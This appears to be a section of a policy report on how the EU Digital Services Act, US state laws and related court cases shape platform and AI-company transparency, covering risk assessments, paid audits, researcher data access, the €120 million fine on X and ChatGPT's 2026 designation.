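The legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that laws like the DSA change how platforms moderate content. A company that must prove its diligence to regulators and auditors has reason to prefer decisions it can standardise and count, much as a bank standardises and counts its compliance checks. Judgements that depend on context are harder to document, so the company may rely on them less.

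So far, the platforms' reports support a weaker version of Keller's worry. Snap changed how it counts and classifies its decisions, but neither Trujillo and colleagues nor the Danish study tested whether any platform had changed what it removes. The worry applies more strongly to AI misuse, where much of the valuable work is slow investigation. A team that spends a month tying a few accounts to a foreign government adds only those accounts to the year's total, while a new classifier can add thousands in a day. If regulators and journalists judge companies by the total, managers will be tempted to fund classifiers over investigations.

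However, without fixed definitions, readers can't tell a change in misuse from a change in counting. Anthropic's figures for banned accounts already have this problem. Standards also make it harder for a company to stop reporting a category in a year when its numbers are bad. Keller's argument is a good reason to keep publishing case narratives in addition to the counts, rather than in place of them.

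### The constitutional limit in the United States

American lawmakers have less freedom to impose such a template. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social-media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged and acted on in those categories. X sued, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express opinions on politically contested subjects. The judges suggested that California could inform consumers less intrusively, for example by requiring companies to disclose whether they moderate a category without having to define it.

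California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce the disputed provisions, but the duty to publish terms of service remained. New York had adopted a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024, and X sued to block it in June 2025.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning threatens some kinds of AI misuse report more than others. California's SB 53 requires notice of deaths and large losses, which a company can report without taking a position on what counts as extremism. A duty to count child-abuse images would probably be defensible too, since criminal law already defines them. Influence operations would be much harder to cover, because a state that wanted regular figures on them would have to make OpenAI say what it regards as disinformation or foreign interference, two of the categories on AB 587's list.

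## The EU's systemic-risk reports, audits and researcher data access

Totals of moderation decisions don't show how people might misuse a service or whether its safeguards work. The Digital Services Act therefore places further duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. They must assess the risks their services create, pay for an audit and give researchers data. The assessments published so far rarely include figures that would show whether a safeguard works, and researchers have struggled to get the data to check for themselves. ChatGPT comes under these duties in January 2027.

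### The yearly cycle

A very large service goes through these steps every year:

1. It assesses its "systemic risks", meaning the harms that its design, functioning or use may cause in society (Article 34). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists what it must cover: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.
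2. It adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks and describes them (Article 35).
3. It hires and pays an independent firm to audit its compliance with the Act (Article 37). For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The company then has a month to set out its response.
4. It sends all these reports to the Commission and a national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit (Article 42).

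A company must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Services publish their assessments only after the audit, so the public reads them late. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, and they published their first assessments in November 2024. The public version may leave out confidential information and details that would make the service easier to attack, but regulators get the full text. An AI company could similarly explain its detection methods to a regulator without publishing them, which partly answers the worry that detailed misuse reports teach offenders how to avoid detection.

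### How Facebook rated child-abuse material

Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the assessments of several social-media platforms. Most of them rate each risk twice: once as it would be without safeguards (the inherent risk) and once with them (the residual risk). Meta gave these ratings for illegal content in 2024, with higher tiers for greater risks:

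| Risk | Facebook: inherent | Facebook: residual | Instagram: inherent | Instagram: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By these ratings, Facebook's safeguards reduce the risk from child-abuse material by three tiers, to the same level as pirated content. But Meta doesn't rate probability and severity separately here, so readers can't tell whether it thinks the safeguards make the abuse rarer or less harmful. The tiers also don't measure how much of the material the safeguards stop, since stopping half of it and stopping nearly all of it could both justify a 2.

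The ratings are also hard to compare between companies. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest rated the spread of illegal content "possible" and its severity "significant", which made the risk medium before safeguards and low after them. Nobody can tell whether that "low" is better or worse than Facebook's tier 2.

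In its 2026 assessment, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it is unclear whether that was all the synthetic video on TikTok or only part of it.

### What regulators made of the assessments

The national regulators, who meet as the European Board for Digital Services, must work with the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best practices for reducing them. The first came out in November 2025. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) says the report relayed the platforms' accounts of covert influence activity around elections and warned that AI moderation could be both a safeguard and a risk. Scott noted that the regulators still depended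 on the companies to flag problems. The regulators put off naming best practices until they had more data on what works, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

The second report, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), drew on the published assessments of 25 services, along with audits, transparency reports and evidence from civil society. It describes more misuse of AI, including realistic fake reviews produced in bulk and photos altered to make people appear naked. *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, mentions programmes that protect public figures from fraudsters who copy their likeness with AI. But the Board again declined to call any measure a best practice, and said that nothing in the report was guidance or a judgement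 on whether a company had complied.

Watolla complains that the first report was mostly a summary, didn't link its claims to particular sources, and didn't compare how common a risk was across services or countries. These are fair criticisms, but another of hers seems to rest on a misreading. She argues that the report covered only harms that had already happened, but in the sentence she cites, the regulators say they do *not* give an overview of risks that have materialised. In the second report, they repeat the sentence and explain that a risk of harm differs from actual harm. Both reports therefore list what could go wrong without trying to establish how often it did, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in misuse than the one Watolla describes.

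### No proof that the safeguards work

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, examined what seven services wrote about elections and public debate in their second published risk assessments. The companies listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures, measured outcomes or reasons for choosing one safeguard over another. The groups rated Meta "very weak" on whether outsiders could assess its safeguards, and Google and LinkedIn "weak".

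To meet this criticism, an AI company would have to publish before-and-after figures. Suppose it introduces a filter against phishing emails. It could report that testers got a usable phishing email in 40% of attempts before the change and 10% after it, while wrongful refusals of ordinary marketing emails rose from 1% to 2%. Readers could then judge whether the filter worked and how often it blocked honest users, which they couldn't do if the company reported only that a risk rating fell from "high" to "low".

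Liberties and EPD also object that platforms blame "bad actors" and neglect their own design, such as the ranking systems that decide which posts people see. This criticism applies less directly to misuse reports, which are about bad actors by definition, but a company can still blame them to avoid discussing its own model. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly treated the images as made elsewhere. The Commission was investigating X at the time over such images from Grok, X's built-in chatbot.

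### Audits by firms the platforms pay

The audits offer some evidence of improvement. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79% in a year, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to better compliance. Its own figures also make the improvement look less impressive:

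- Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative opinion overall. That is 83%, against 84% the year before.
- The 79% counts every obligation equally. All the services passed on having a contact point for authorities, but only 32% got a fully positive opinion on the basic duty to assess risks, and 30% on the duty to reduce them.
- Auditors reached no conclusion on those two duties for 17% to 18% of services, mainly because the Commission was investigating them. The audits therefore had least to offer on several of the platforms that regulators doubted most.
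- Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor judged whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation within the article, which may exaggerate the change.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The many negative opinions suggest that auditors do criticise their clients, some of them repeatedly. FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub, rejected the site's arguments against checking the age of all visitors and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks. Auditors could also be lenient by testing less thoroughly, which is harder to rule out because KPMG found that some auditors don't consistently report how they tested each obligation.

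The audits uncovered practical failings relevant to misuse. Some services lacked the technical means to track repeat offenders, and some were slow to tell the police about suspected threats to people's lives. Auditors also found transparency reports that didn't match the company's internal data, and decisions that never reached the Transparency Database. These problems may explain some of the mismatched counts that researchers later found.

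### Two routes to the data

Researchers who don't want to rely on what a company reports can ask for data under Article 40. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. For public data, such as posts anyone can see, researchers apply directly to the company. For non-public data, they must first become vetted researchers. A national regulator checks them and their project, then sends the company a "reasoned request" on their behalf. The Irish regulator decides most of these cases because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

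The vetted route opened in October 2025 and has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, through the Dutch regulator. *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), published by the DSA Observatory, reports that Ireland's regulator rejected the application in February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the team hadn't shown well enough that it was free of commercial interests or that it could keep the data secure. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot of the process, so less experienced applicants may well find applying harder.

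By July 2026, regulators had received 77 applications, according to AKOS. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September that regulators had approved none. Two weeks earlier, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine had written that the research group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch may only have applied, or Weller's information may have been out of date. Either way, very few researchers had obtained access.

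Approval doesn't guarantee useful data either. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that mediation may follow. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word narrowly, to mean anonymised totals in datasets they have already prepared.

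Platforms mainly object that their data are sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies sell such data to paying customers. Her reply works well against a social network that sells access to posts, but less well against an AI company, whose users may have typed in their medical history or a legal problem. Checking what a misuse classifier misses means reading unflagged chats, and nearly all of those come from innocent people. Vetted researchers must already meet strict security standards and assess the effects on privacy. A regulator could also require them to read chats on the company's premises, with names removed. Anonymised totals would protect users better, but researchers would then depend on the classifier they are studying.

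### The fine on X

The Commission has enforced the public-data route once. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising library and obstacles to researchers. X had restricted who could apply, delayed reviewing applications, set tight quotas and banned scraping (collecting public posts automatically). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of where they work or forbid scraping in their terms.

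X and its owner, Elon Musk, appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. In September, the US government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission is acting beyond its territory and holding Musk and unrelated companies responsible for X's conduct. The judges could accept the objection about Musk without deciding what researchers are entitled to. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court.

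X also agreed to make changes while the appeal continued. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access on 16 July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027 for better access, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation.

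### ChatGPT enters the strictest tier

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, relying on OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly users of the search function in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since put the monthly average at 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

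From then on, OpenAI must carry out the yearly cycle, publish a library of its ads and answer researchers' data requests. The duty to assess new features before launch may be especially demanding because AI companies update their models often. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that there is little guidance on how to do this for an AI service. If OpenAI's first assessment takes as long to appear as the first platforms' did, it will be public in about spring 2028. Anthropic's Claude is not among the 28 designated services, so Anthropic has none of these duties.

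Researchers studying misuse of ChatGPT will probably depend on the vetted route, because the public route covers only what anyone can see on ChatGPT, and chats are private. The rules that the Commission enforced against X would therefore give them little help.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because many chats involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision doesn't seem to separate search from ordinary chat. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment. OpenAI could counter that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging.

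The wording of Article 34 also leaves unclear whether companies must assess misuse of a related system. It covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems", but refers only to "the use made of their services". If chat is merely a related system, OpenAI could argue that it must assess how chat works but not what criminals do with it. The Commission could reply that a model's tendency to write a phishing email when asked is part of how it works. No court has ruled on this.

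If chat is covered, influence operations are the kind of misuse that best fits the risk categories, because the Act names harm to civic discourse and elections and doesn't require the content to be illegal. But the Act covers only risks in the EU, so OpenAI could leave out the Russian operation in Latin America unless it also affected Europeans.

Fraud probably counts too, because the Act's explanatory recitals mention misuse of services "for criminal offences" and the regulators' second report lists scams among the risks. However, the Act's main text is narrower and refers to illegal content spread "through" a service, and a scammer who writes a message in ChatGPT usually sends it some other way.

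Malware is the least certain case. The same recital could cover criminal hacking, and an attack on a power grid would threaten public security. But exploits are often legal, because defenders need them for testing, and a ransomware attack on one company may not count as a systemic risk.

Even where a category clearly applies, Article 34 requires an analysis of the risk, not an account of each case. OpenAI could rate influence operations "medium" before safeguards and "low" after them, as Pinterest did for illegal content, without describing any operation.
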